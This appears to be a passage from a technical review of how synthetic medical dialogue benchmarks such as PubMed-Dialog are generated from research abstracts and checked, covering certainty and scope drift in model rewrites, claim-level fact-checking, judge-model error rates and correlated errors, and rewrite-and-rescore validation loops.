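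Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. On the scientific sentences, three of the five did so by a factor of 1.5 to 2, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered it about equally often. On the radiology sentences, Llama lowered certainty more often, and the other four raised it more often. The models were especially likely to raise the certainty of cautious sentences. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano did so for 50% to 75% of the scientific sentences that were least certain to begin with.

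These percentages include slight changes, which people often judge differently. When 129 people compared a sample of 240 pairs, their agreement was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge model's verdicts were closer to the average human opinion than a typical participant's were. The overall rates are therefore more trustworthy than the verdict on any single sentence.

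Larger models sometimes preserved certainty better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of the sentences it rewrote as news, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But GPT-5.4, at 46.1%, did no better than its smallest version.

The team also had models paraphrase their own paraphrases. After one pass by Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% of the radiology sentences expressed more certainty than the originals. After five passes, 40% did, while the share expressing less certainty hardly changed. Radiology reports contain about three times as many words such as "may" and "suggests" as the scientific sentences, so more of these words remained to be lost with each pass. In the scientific sentences, most of the change occurred in the first paraphrase. Each pass started from the previous paraphrase, so a rewriting process that goes back to the abstract may behave differently.

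Belem and colleagues had models summarize and rewrite 500 whole abstracts from the social and life sciences, a task somewhat closer to turning an abstract into a dialogue than rewording single sentences is. They matched the claims in each output with those in the abstract and found that certainty changed in 15.0% to 24.8% of the matched claims. Changes were less frequent than for single sentences, but a larger share of them were increases, which were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases. The team calls these results initial evidence because it has not yet validated the matching step against human judgments.

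PubMed-Dialog's prompt pulls in both directions, because it asks for caution but bans the attributions that show a claim isn't settled.

A direct instruction to preserve certainty would probably reduce the distortion but not eliminate it. When Belem and colleagues told their models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so an average over the whole collection would look unbiased even though about two in five sentences were still more or less certain than the original.

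### Widened scope

A study's results apply first to the people or animals in it. Whether they hold for others depends partly on how the researchers chose their subjects. This question is easy to miss in a conversation because people ask about their own illness or about patients in general, and a natural answer is equally general.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined ten language models' summaries of scientific abstracts and articles, 4,900 in all. They looked for three changes that make a result broader. A summary may make a claim about a whole category without saying how many of its members it covers, as in "parental warmth is protective". It may put a result in the present tense where the researchers used the past. Or it may turn a finding into a recommendation.

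One of the abstracts reports that a weekly dose of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It also specifies the doses and the patients' other treatments. The dialogue written by Llama 3.3 70B calls the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease and omits the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

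GPT-4o, which the team used through ChatGPT, was among the worst. Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 had a conclusion that was general in one of these ways. So did 65 of GPT-4o's summaries after a simple request, and 80 after a prompt that told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. Peters and Chin-Yee aren't sure why the count rose after the warning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count fell from 31 to 24 with the same prompt. None of the three Claude models in the study differed significantly from the original abstracts.

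The team also compared language models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a general conclusion were nearly five times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained general conclusions.

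The criteria are strict and depend partly on grammar. "Coffee does not cause extra heartbeats" counts as broader than "coffee did not cause extra heartbeats". The present tense may be justified if the evidence is good, but Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether it was. They treated the researchers' wording as the standard, which is the right choice for measuring faithfulness but gives little indication of how many of the summaries would mislead a doctor.

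Peters and Chin-Yee studied summaries, but PubMed-Dialog probably has the same problem. The same model wrote the dialogues, and its prompt required it to present findings as general knowledge, which is hard to do without the general, present-tense statements that Peters and Chin-Yee counted as too broad. Recommendations should be less common, since the prompt also ruled out medical advice.

Some of the widening is already in the abstracts. By the same criteria, 108 of the 200 abstracts in the study had a general conclusion, though most of those came from general science journals rather than medical ones. Sun and colleagues' conclusion about ascorbic acid is also general, since it doesn't mention mice.

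Studies conflict on whether making a model's output less random reduces drift. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a general conclusion were 76% lower when they set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 instead of 0.7. Belem and colleagues found more certainty distortion at 0 than at their usual setting of 1. The two studies used different models and measured different kinds of drift, so both results may be right.

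### Contradictions and inconsistencies between turns

A model can introduce a contradiction when it rewords a comparison. Another abstract in Peters and Chin-Yee's collection reports that patients had more blood clots with aspirin than with the drug enoxaparin after a hip or knee replacement. Llama 3.3 70B correctly reworded this to say that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing clots. It had to reverse the order of the drugs and replace "more clots" with "more effective". If it had made only one of these changes, the summary would have wrongly implied that aspirin works better.

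New findings are another likely source of contradictions. If an abstract reports that a common treatment doesn't work, a model trained on thousands of texts in favor of the treatment may write that it works. PubMed-Dialog is exposed to this problem because it uses recent research.

None of these studies counts contradictions of a source separately. In PubMed-Dialog's first round, only 57 of the 10,930 dialogues scored 3 or lower for agreement with the abstract, so outright contradictions were probably rare if the scoring caught them. Yanagita and colleagues found a few serious errors in their clinical dialogues, including a doctor who says that an incurable disease can be cured. That statement contradicts medical knowledge, whether or not it also contradicts the history.

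The same team found dialogues in which the doctor bases a diagnosis on test results, although nobody has mentioned a test. In others, the doctor asks for information that the patient has already given. A model has many chances to make such mistakes in a conversation of 50 turns. PubMed-Dialog's conversations are much shorter, and GPT-4o wrote each one in a single response, with its earlier answers in context. This may be why only 41 first drafts scored below the maximum for internal consistency.

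A consistent dialogue can still be wrong throughout. If an early answer leaves out that a study was done in mice, a later answer about patients will not contradict it.

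## How a dialogue is checked against its source

A checker receives a dialogue and its source abstract and decides whether the dialogue passes. People can do this, but most builders use a language model when there are thousands of dialogues. The model may score the dialogue as a whole, test its claims one at a time, or answer questions and compare the answers based on the dialogue with those based on the abstract. Builders also combine the results of several models.

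### Scoring the whole dialogue

The simplest method uses a rubric, a written list of qualities with a scale for each. A judge model reads the abstract, the dialogue and the rubric, then scores each quality, often with a short explanation. PubMed-Dialog's three scores came from such a rubric. *PlainQAFact* (2025), a paper on plain-language summaries of biomedical research, includes a prompt for a single score from 0 to 100 on how well a text agrees with the scientific abstract.

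Scoring the whole dialogue at once takes one request, and the judge sees the entire conversation, so it can notice when a late answer conflicts with an early one. But a single score covers perhaps ten claims, so a short false statement can go unnoticed among true ones, and a rewriter can't tell from a score of 4 what to fix.

Fluent conversation can also hide obvious faults. In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2025) had language models and people rate the same open-ended chats. In one chat, the user asks for recent data on religious trends, and the chatbot replies by asking whether the user has seen any. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the conversation 5 out of 5 and praised the chatbot for addressing the user's questions. A human annotator gave it 3.5 because the chatbot hadn't answered.

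Checks can miss factual errors partly because the criterion is vague. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) describes a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, which cites a calculus page defining it as an infinite sum. The page is relevant to the claim but doesn't support it. When six models judged such cases, they disagreed more often about relevance than about support, usually because something was on topic but factually wrong. A dialogue written from an abstract is nearly always on topic, so a judge that treats being on topic as support will pass almost any dialogue.

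Specific instructions make judge models much more reliable. In *MedMT-Bench* (2026), a test of long medical conversations, six judge models agreed with human reviewers about 40% of the time without a list of points to test for, and 85% to 92% of the time with one. For a benchmark like PubMed-Dialog, someone would have to write such a list for every abstract.

### Testing one claim at a time

A more thorough method splits the dialogue into single claims. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) gives the example "the area is dense, with 8,440 residents and excellent transit", which contains three claims. Any of them could be wrong while the others are right.

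*KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of conversations about medicine, finance and law, uses two language models to check answers. One splits an answer into statements, and the other compares each statement with a trusted text and picks one of three verdicts. "Entailment" means that the statement must be true if the text is, "contradiction" means that it must be false, and "neutral" means that it could be either. The verdicts show a rewriter which statements to change.

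The comparison can run in both directions. Let S be the number of statements in the answer and S⁺ the number that the trusted text entails. Let F be the number of facts in the trusted text and F⁺ the number that the answer conveys. Then

precision = S⁺ / S and recall = F⁺ / F

Additions and contradictions lower precision, while omissions lower recall. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) applies the same two measures to conclusions that models draw from medical evidence. Recall would always be low for PubMed-Dialog's short dialogues, so a builder would have to mark the facts that every dialogue must include, such as the species studied. Chen and colleagues similarly list "must-have" facts for each question.

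Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. The splitting model that Chen and colleagues used missed 5.9% of the claims in 100 answers, and later steps can't check a claim that was missed. A model can also drop a claim's qualification, turning "it may help, at least in mice" into "it helps".

Three verdicts are too few for claims that are partly right. If a trial included only women over 50, a claim about everyone with migraine would be labeled neutral, and so would an invented side effect. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), which compares medical claims with the abstracts of clinical trials, adds the labels "partially supports" and "partially refutes" for results that hold only in a subgroup or under certain conditions. A checker with these labels could distinguish claims that apply a finding too broadly from claims that are invented.

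### Comparing answers to questions

Q², a method that Honovich and colleagues published in 2021 for grounded dialogue, tests claims indirectly by generating questions about them. A program picks a name or phrase from the assistant's reply and writes a question that the phrase answers. A second program answers the question from the source text, and the method compares that answer with the phrase. If a drug produces a fall of ten points in the dialogue but four in the source, the answers to "How many points did it fall?" differ, which reveals the error. The score measures how often the answers match.

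This method works well for names and numbers, which PubMed-Dialog's instructions tell the generator to avoid, but badly for hedges. "Magnesium prevents some attacks" and "magnesium may prevent some attacks" both give the answer "magnesium" to the question of what prevents attacks. The method also misses errors that no question covers. *PlainQAFact* still uses it, and one of its prompts has GPT-4o list the most important keywords in a summary as the answers to build questions around. More recent checkers mostly test the claim directly.

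### Why dialogue is harder to check than a summary

A sentence in a summary usually names its subject, but people in conversation replace names with "it" or leave them out. Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DialFact*, collected 22,245 conversational claims with evidence from Wikipedia and found that checkers trained on ordinary written claims did poorly on them. In one example, someone mentions family in Ireland and gets the reply, "It is an island in the north Atlantic right?" A checker has to work out that "it" means Ireland before testing the claim.

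In the liver cancer dialogue, the user's last question is whether "this approach" improves overall outcomes. The phrase refers to adding ascorbic acid to immunotherapy, which comes up only in the third answer. A checker that interprets the phrase as immunotherapy alone will test a different claim and probably pass it, because immunotherapy is an established treatment.

Identifying what depends on earlier turns is difficult for models too. *SimXAI* (2026) compared a judge model with human annotators on conversations in which an assistant explains the predictions of other AI systems. The judge and the annotators agreed about 90% of the time on whether answers were faithful to the underlying data. Their agreement on whether a question depended on earlier turns was also about 90% in one domain but only 76.6% in the other.

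Dialogue also mixes facts with opinions. Gupta and colleagues' annotators had trouble agreeing on whether some remarks contained a checkable fact. One was the claim that Guns N' Roses was the greatest rock band of all time. GPT-4o's statement that managing side effects is a "crucial" part of cancer treatment is hard to classify for the same reason.

Earlier turns can show what a word like "it" refers to, but accepting them as evidence is risky. Under a judge prompt in *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026), a claim passes if either the source passage or the earlier conversation supports it. The prompt is used to check new answers to conversations from FaithDial, where people had already corrected the earlier turns. In a dialogue that a model has just written, the same rule would pass a claim in the third answer because the model had invented it in the first.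 A builder should use earlier turns to fill in the missing words, then compare the completed claim with the abstract alone.

### One dialogue, checked twice

In the invented trial, 60 women aged 50 to 65 with migraine took magnesium or a placebo. Suppose the abstract reports that women who took magnesium had fewer attacks, that their attacks were no shorter, and that three of them stopped because of diarrhea. It concludes that magnesium may prevent some attacks in women of this age.

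In the dialogue, which is also invented, a user asks whether magnesium helps with migraine after 50. The assistant answers, "It may prevent some attacks in women aged 50 to 65." The user asks about the attacks that still come, and the assistant answers, "Those tend to be shorter with it." The user asks whether to take magnesium, and the assistant recommends talking to a doctor.

A judge with a rubric might well give this dialogue 5 out of 5 for agreement with the abstract. It is on topic, it keeps the word "may" and the age range, and it ends cautiously. The false answer is seven words long and mentions neither magnesium nor migraine. A good judge could still catch it, but nothing in the method forces the judge to look at that sentence separately. Claim checking does:

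| Claim with the missing words filled in | What the abstract reports | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Magnesium may prevent some migraine attacks in women aged 50 to 65. | Magnesium may prevent some attacks in women of this age. | Entailment |
| The migraine attacks that women still have tend to be shorter with magnesium. | The attacks were no shorter. | Contradiction |
| The user should talk to a doctor before taking magnesium. | Nothing on this point | Neutral |

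The last row needs a rule because PubMed-Dialog's prompt calls for referrals to a professional, and a checker that fails every neutral claim would reject nearly every dialogue that follows the prompt.

The dialogue also leaves out the diarrhea, which only the comparison in the other direction, from the abstract's facts to the dialogue, would reveal.

### When the abstract and established knowledge disagree

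The checks described so far compare a dialogue only with its abstract. A benchmark builder who also wants factual accuracy has to check the dialogue against established knowledge. A claim can pass one check and fail the other, so the builder has to decide whether to keep true background that isn't in the abstract, and which source to follow when the abstract contradicts established knowledge.

*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* labels every claim twice, once for whether it came from the supplied text and once for whether it is correct, and the supplied text takes precedence. This seems the right choice for a benchmark that tests whether a model uses a document, but it means that an abstract's mistakes are counted as correct answers. Requiring a dialogue to pass both checks avoids that, though it will tend to remove new and surprising findings, which are much of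 the reason for using recent research.

"Established knowledge" also needs a definition. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fact-checker's score depends on which sources count as evidence and the conditions under which it judges each claim. The paper's Japanese benchmark of 1,913 claims therefore fixes in advance the web sources and the date on which a claim has to be true. If someone building a medical benchmark simply asks a model about "established knowledge", the model has to rely on its memory for both the sources and the date.

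Even a judge told to consider only the source may be influenced by what is true. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects to turn into sentences. The team had made some of the facts false by swapping names or dates. A judge model, Kimi K3, and human annotators scored how faithful the sentences were to the lists. On a scale from 1 to 5, Kimi's scores were 0.35 points higher than the humans' for true facts but only 0.16 higher for false ones. The difference is small, but a judge with this bias would score dialogues less generously when their abstracts contradict common belief.

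### How often checkers are wrong

The largest comparison with human labels is LLM-AggreFact, which contains 29,320 test claims from eleven datasets, each with a source document. It scores checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject. Guessing gives 50%. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report that the best systems reached about 79.5% in November 2026. Their own system scored from 60% to 91%, depending on the dataset.

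The average hides a weakness in catching errors. GauntletScore combines several models, and two of them, used alone, each accepted about 89% of the supported claims but caught only about 67% of the unsupported ones.

Smaller comparisons cover other kinds of text. For *MedProbeBench* (2026), three senior medical experts judged whether references supported clinical claims. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator labelled the sentences of 100 summaries. Chen and colleagues and Kochelka and colleagues also compared their checkers' judgments with people's.

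| Source | Material with human labels | Checker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MedProbeBench* | 200 pairs of a clinical claim and a reference | GPT-4.1 | Precision 87.3%, recall 85.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,687 pairs of a statement and a text | Qwen2.5-14B | 83% correct |
| *Averaging Bias* | 492 sentences from summaries | Qwen3-32B | 10% to 14% wrong, depending on the dataset |
| *Averaging Bias* | The same sentences | Llama-3.1-8B | Up to 29% wrong |
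| Kochelka and colleagues | 108 short texts with scores from 1 to 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Same score as the human for 70% |

The last row matters to a builder who accepts only perfect scores. In a larger sample of 540 texts, Claude Opus 5's score was within one point of the human's 89% of the time. That is good enough for comparing averages, but for this builder a one-point error decides whether a dialogue passes.

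None of these tests used medical dialogues written from abstracts, so their figures don't directly give an error rate for PubMed-Dialog. Short abstracts should make checking easier, but the pronouns in dialogue make it harder. The closest evidence on dialogue comes from *CompliBench* (2026), which planted violations of a company's rules in customer conversations and asked models to find them. Even leading models had only modest accuracy, criticizing sound turns and missing real violations.

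All six models that Niwa and colleagues tested as checkers were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. This matters for a benchmark dialogue because direct answers are the core of its reference responses.

### When several models agree

Agreement between checkers can be strong evidence that their verdict is right. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, two models both accepted 5,911 claims with high confidence, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right. But these were only a fifth of the claims tested, and probably the easiest ones.

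When the checking models disagree, the result depends on the voting rule. GauntletScore counts a contradiction only if at least two of its three models find it. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it wrongly rejected fewer supported claims than the strictest of those models did alone, but it let more unsupported ones through. This suits a company whose clients dislike false alarms. A benchmark builder should prefer to reject a dialogue after a single objection, because a new one costs only a few cents.

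But that rule also discards sound material. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) had two models from different developers check claims about statistics, and 16% of the claims were rejected by at least one model. Most of one model's rejections were for slight rounding, which the instructions for writing the claims had allowed.

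Models also tend to make the same mistakes, which is a more serious problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as correct if it would have given them itself, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

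Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the cost of shared errors as a number of independent judges. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they are worth

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges whose errors are unrelated. Five small models, each with two different prompts, served as ten judges and picked the better of two responses. The correlation between their errors was 0.206, so the ten were worth about 3.5 judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4. Their majority vote was still right 93.3% of the time, more often than that of any other group in the comparison. Shared errors make a unanimous verdict less reassuring, but they don't make a weak panel better than a strong one.

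The evidence suggests that using a checker from a different company than the generator, a common precaution, helps only a little. In Kim and colleagues' data, sharing a company raised the rate of identical wrong answers by 2 to 7 percentage points. Hossain and colleagues found about the same error correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model built only to choose among fixed answers. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated the mistake, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent.

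Chen and colleagues found that their checker, a Qwen model, was no more lenient or accurate on answers by a Qwen model than on answers by three other models. Their checker could compare every claim with a trusted text, whereas the models in Kim and colleagues' study relied on memory. Shared errors are therefore probably less dangerous when a checker compares a claim with the abstract than when it judges background that the abstract doesn't cover. For example, if GPT-4o adds a false but plausible side effect from memory, a similar model checking for factual accuracy may accept it because it learned the same error.

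### Testing the checker

A builder can measure a checker's errors by giving it dialogues with known faults. *DialFact* used programs to insert "not", swap one name for another and replace adjectives with their opposites. *InFi-Check* (2026) makes ten versions of each text, one without errors and nine that each contain a different kind of error. *SIN-Bench* (2026) includes harder cases, in which a conclusion sounds plausible but part of the necessary evidence is missing.

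Planted errors show which kinds of error a checker misses, but they are often cruder than natural ones. A checker may catch every swapped drug name and still overlook places where the dialogue drops a "may" from the abstract. The planted set should therefore include omissions and claims that are more certain or broader than the source supports. People also have to read the altered texts, because a change doesn't always make a statement false.

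Natural errors need expert labels, and the experts shouldn't see the checker's verdict first. The annotator for *Averaging Bias* and those for Kochelka and colleagues' study worked without seeing any model's predictions. Kochelka's team also adjusted the judge's instructions on 540 texts and kept another 108 for testing. One judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, gave the same score as the human for 54.8% of the texts used for the adjustment but only 48.1% of the new ones.

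Experts also disagree with each other. Chen and colleagues' three annotators had pairwise kappas of 0.60 to 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Since the annotators don't always match the majority label themselves, a checker can't be expected to match it perfectly.

The results should give two rates:

false acceptance rate = defective items passed / all defective items

false rejection rate = sound items failed / all sound items

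A high rate of agreement with human labels isn't enough to show that a checker catches errors. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agreed with human annotators on 122 of 130 texts, or 93.8%, when judging faithfulness. Only eight of the texts were unfaithful, and GPT-5 caught one. A program that passed every text would also have scored 93.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the annotators only slightly more often, on 96.2% of the texts, but caught six of the eight.

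Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and a checker has the rates of Hobbs and Hinson's two models. It catches 67 of the unsupported claims but also rejects 99 of the 900 sound ones, so most of the claims it rejects are sound. Of the 834 claims that pass, 33 are unsupported, so the error rate falls from 10% to 4%.

False rejections add up when a dialogue passes only if the checker accepts every claim. If the checker had an 89% chance of accepting each supported claim and its errors were independent, a dialogue with ten claims, all supported, would pass only 31% of the time. A high failure rate therefore doesn't show that most dialogues contain errors.

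### How many dialogues people have to read

To find out how many errors remain after checking, people have to read a random sample of the dialogues that passed. If they read 300 and find no errors, the builder can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the passed dialogues contain an error, but can't conclude that none do. If 1% contained an error, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

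If 15 of the 300 dialogues are defective, the estimate is 5%, with a margin of

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 300) ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5 percentage points either way. The true rate is then probably between 2.5% and 7.5%. These calculations treat the dialogues as independent. Three hundred claims from 60 dialogues would give less certainty, because errors in the same dialogue tend to go together.

The same sample gives only a rough estimate of the false acceptance rate, which is measured on defective dialogues alone. If 5% of 300 unchecked dialogues had errors, about 15 would be defective. If a checker caught ten of those, its catch rate would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. With 300 planted errors and the same catch rate, the margin would be about 5 points, but the estimate would apply only to errors like the planted ones.

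Checking every conversation by hand takes a lot of time. Chen and colleagues had people review the 4,467 facts in their 801 reference answers. The first round of corrections took about 200 person-hours, and a second round, in which annotators reviewed one another's work, took about 100. Together, the two rounds took about 22 minutes per answer. The annotators had backgrounds in finance or computer science rather than medicine. If a PubMed-Dialog conversation took as long, reviewing all 10,930 would take about 4,100 hours, reviewing the test set about 410, and auditing 300 conversations a little over 110.

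## How dialogues are scored, rewritten and scored again

The three validation rounds of PubMed-Dialog relied on scores for whole dialogues. An appendix to *Efficient Tuning of Large Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* lists three criteria: factual accuracy, internal consistency and source consistency, which is the paper's name for faithfulness to the abstract. The procedure fits into four steps:

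1. Score each dialogue from 1 to 5 on each criterion.
2. Accept the dialogue if all three scores are 5.
3. Otherwise, have GPT-4o rewrite it to remove unsupported material and bring it closer to the abstract.
4. Score the new version and go back to step 2. Stop after the third round of scoring.

In the invented magnesium dialogue, the assistant wrongly says that the remaining attacks tend to be shorter. If the scorer detects the error, it might give a 4 for source consistency. GPT-4o could then change the answer to "Those last about as long as before" or delete the exchange about the length of attacks. Either version would deserve a 5.

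The table shows the results. Each group of three numbers gives the dialogues that scored 3 or lower, 4, and 5.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues scored | 10,930 | 2,046 | 732 |
| Source consistency | 57 / 1,961 / 8,912 | 1 / 712 / 1,333 | 0 / 399 / 333 |
| Internal consistency | 1 / 40 / 10,889 | 0 / 3 / 2,043 | 0 / 3 / 729 |
| Factual accuracy | 19 / 686 / 10,225 | 0 / 148 / 1,898 | 0 / 70 / 662 |
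| Passed on all three | 8,884 (81.28%) | 1,314 (64.22%) | 321 (43.85%) |

The pass rate fell from round to round, but only failed dialogues went on to the next round, so the later rounds contained harder dialogues.

### Why dialogues failed

Nearly every failure involved source consistency: 2,018 of 2,046 in the first round, 713 of 732 in the second and 399 of 411 in the third.

The other two scores had little effect on which dialogues passed. In the first round, only 28 dialogues failed without also failing on source consistency. 705 dialogues scored below 5 for factual accuracy, so at least 677 of them failed on both criteria. This may be because nearly all of GPT-4o's medical mistakes were additions to the abstract, or because a scorer that had marked a dialogue down on one criterion tended to mark it down on another.

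The reverse was much less common. About two thirds of the first-round failures (between 1,300 and 1,341) had a perfect score on the other two criteria. In these dialogues, the scorer marked down something that it rated as medically correct, or at least did not rate as wrong. This would include true background information, and might include a claim that left out a "may".

Almost all the low scores were 4s. If the team had accepted 4 as well as 5, between 57 and 77 first drafts would have failed instead of 2,046. The loop therefore depended almost entirely on the scorer's ability to tell a 4 from a 5, but the appendix describes only scores of 1 (poor quality) and 5 (high quality). The comparison by Kochelka and colleagues also showed that judge models and people often disagree about one-point differences.

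A dialogue could evidently score 5 for source consistency without strictly following its abstract. The generation prompt told GPT-4o to encourage users to consult a professional, which abstracts rarely do, but 81% of first drafts passed. The liver cancer dialogue in the test set still mentions fatigue and skin reactions, which are not in the abstract. Either the scorer gave it a 5 for source consistency or it is one of the dialogues that never passed.

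### The dialogues that never passed

Adding up the three rounds gives

8,884 + 1,314 + 321 = 10,519

dialogues that passed, or 96.2% of the 10,930. The other 411, or 3.8%, had still not passed when the scoring ended. The main text of the paper describes the team as refining the dialogues until they met the required standards, which is not quite what the table shows. The appendix is more careful and concedes that the dataset isn't perfect. None of the 411 scored below 4 on anything in the last round, so by the scorer's standard their faults were small.

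Zhang and colleagues don't say what they did with these dialogues, but they probably kept them. They give the size of the finished dataset as 10.9k, which matches the total of 10,930 with these dialogues included. Without them, the total would be 10,519, which rounds to 10.5k. Counting the dialogues in the released data would test this inference from a rounded figure.

It is also unclear whether GPT-4o rewrote the 411 dialogues again after the third round of scoring. Only two rewrites fit between three rounds of scoring, but the paper's phrase "three rounds of evaluation and regeneration" could mean that a third rewrite followed. If so, the final versions of these dialogues were not scored.

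Either way, the team could easily fix this by leaving out the 411 dialogues, or by publishing each dialogue's final scores so that users could decide for themselves.

### What the paper leaves out

The paper doesn't clearly identify the scorer. GPT-4o is the most likely candidate, because it wrote and rewrote the dialogues and later judged the tested models' answers. Zhang and colleagues also propose using different language models for generation and evaluation in future work, which suggests that the same model both wrote and scored the dialogues.

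The appendices include the prompt for generating the dialogues and two prompts for judging tested models, but none for scoring or rewriting the dialogues. Other researchers therefore can't repeat the validation. They also can't tell whether the scorer explained its scores, or whether GPT-4o saw the explanations when it rewrote a dialogue. If GPT-4o didn't see any explanations, it may have changed sentences that were fine.

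The most serious gap is that the paper reports no human check of the dialogues. In its human evaluation, twelve graduate students with expertise in language processing and bioinformatics rated the tested models' answers for relevance, informativeness and fluency. The answers covered 400 dialogue contexts, 200 of them from the PubMed-Dialog test set, with three students rating each. The students were not asked whether the stored dialogues agreed with their abstracts.

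The same exercise compared the students' ratings with GPT-4o's. Agreement was fair to moderate, with kappas from about 0.24 to 0.55, and Zhang and colleagues take this as support for using GPT-4o as a judge. It may support that use for those three qualities, but it doesn't show how well any scorer could tell a source consistency of 4 from a 5. The students made 1,200 sets of ratings in all, and the same effort would have been enough for a useful audit.

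### Other rules for items that fail

Rewriting is only one way to deal with an item that fails its check.

**Discarding after a second disagreement.** In DIAMONDS, the benchmark of discussions about changing quantities, Ghosh and colleagues had two models solve each problem and judge whether the script was consistent and the question answerable. If the models disagreed, the researchers showed them both solutions and had them check the script again. They discarded the script if the models disagreed a second time.

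The second attempt saves a good script when one model has only made an arithmetic mistake. It also makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because a model that sees the other's answer may adopt it even if it is wrong. Roughly 9% of audited samples turned out to be invalid, although the two models had agreed on them.

Ghosh and colleagues had both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o turn scripts into conversations, but left GPT-4o's versions out of the benchmark because they found them unnatural and full of errors. If many failures come from one model, changing the model may help more than repairing its output piece by piece.

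The strictest automatic rule is in *MDBench* (Peper, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions that require information from several documents. GPT-4o edits a table from Wikipedia to create a difficult question, then writes one document for each row. After several checks of the intermediate steps, GPT-4o answers the question three times, using material that a tested model never sees, such as the original table and the plan for editing it. *MDBench* discards the item if any answer differs from the stored one.

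Only about 32% of the generated items passed the automatic checks, so a benchmark of 1,000 items needed roughly 3,100 candidates. A graduate student trained for the task then reviewed a sample of the items that passed and found 87% of them valid. The released benchmark has 300 items that passed this human review and 700 that passed only the automatic checks. If 87% of those 700 are also valid, about 90 are defective.

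**Correcting each turn as it is written.** MEDAL, by Mendonça and colleagues, generates casual chats between a chatbot and a simulated user, both played by language models. Before the chat continues, a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, checks whether each message from the simulated user sounds natural and suits the person and situation described. If it doesn't, the model playing the user tries again, using the rejected message and a short comment from the judge. It gets up to ten attempts at the opening message and five at each later one. Five were enough about 90% of the time, and when they weren't, the chat ended there.

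The judge did not check for factual errors, and it ignored the chatbot's replies because the team wanted to study the chatbots' mistakes. People who read 600 of the chats gave the simulated user 4 or 5 out of 5 for sounding human in 98% of them. The loop still missed some basic failures, and GPT-4.1 later removed the 6.44% of the 38,400 chats in which the simulated user had switched languages or started to act as the chatbot.

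For a dialogue based on an abstract, the judge would compare each answer with the abstract instead. Unlike PubMed-Dialog's loop, this check could catch an invented claim in the first answer before the third answer builds on it. The writer would also receive an explanation of the error. But Mendonça and colleagues point out that their users' messages have to match the judge's standard of quality. A writer that retries until one judge accepts its answers would have the same problem with facts, because the answers would only have to match that judge's assessment.

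**Review by models, then experts.** *SIN-Bench* tests whether models can answer questions about long scientific papers and point to the text and figures that support their answers. Several models write the candidate items, and three models score each item's question, answer and evidence from 1 to 5. An item needs majority approval and a score of at least 4 in every category.

That threshold is lower than PubMed-Dialog's, but the scores are more informative. The published prompt for judging the evidence behind summaries defines a 4 as mostly faithful evidence with minor omissions and no critical mismatch, and a 3 as evidence with noticeable gaps. The judge must justify its score in a paragraph and may use only the excerpt from the paper.

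The surviving items then go to 24 graduate students. Two or three of them check each item independently, and senior researchers settle disagreements. The reviewers can correct a wrong number or a misplaced reference instead of rejecting the item. Approved items serve as examples for the next batch, which probably improves the new items but may also make them more alike. About 3,200 candidates produced 490 finished items.

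### What each rule costs

| Benchmark | Condition for passing | After a failure | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed-Dialog | 5 out of 5 on three criteria | GPT-4o rewrites the dialogue | 10,519 of 10,930 passed |
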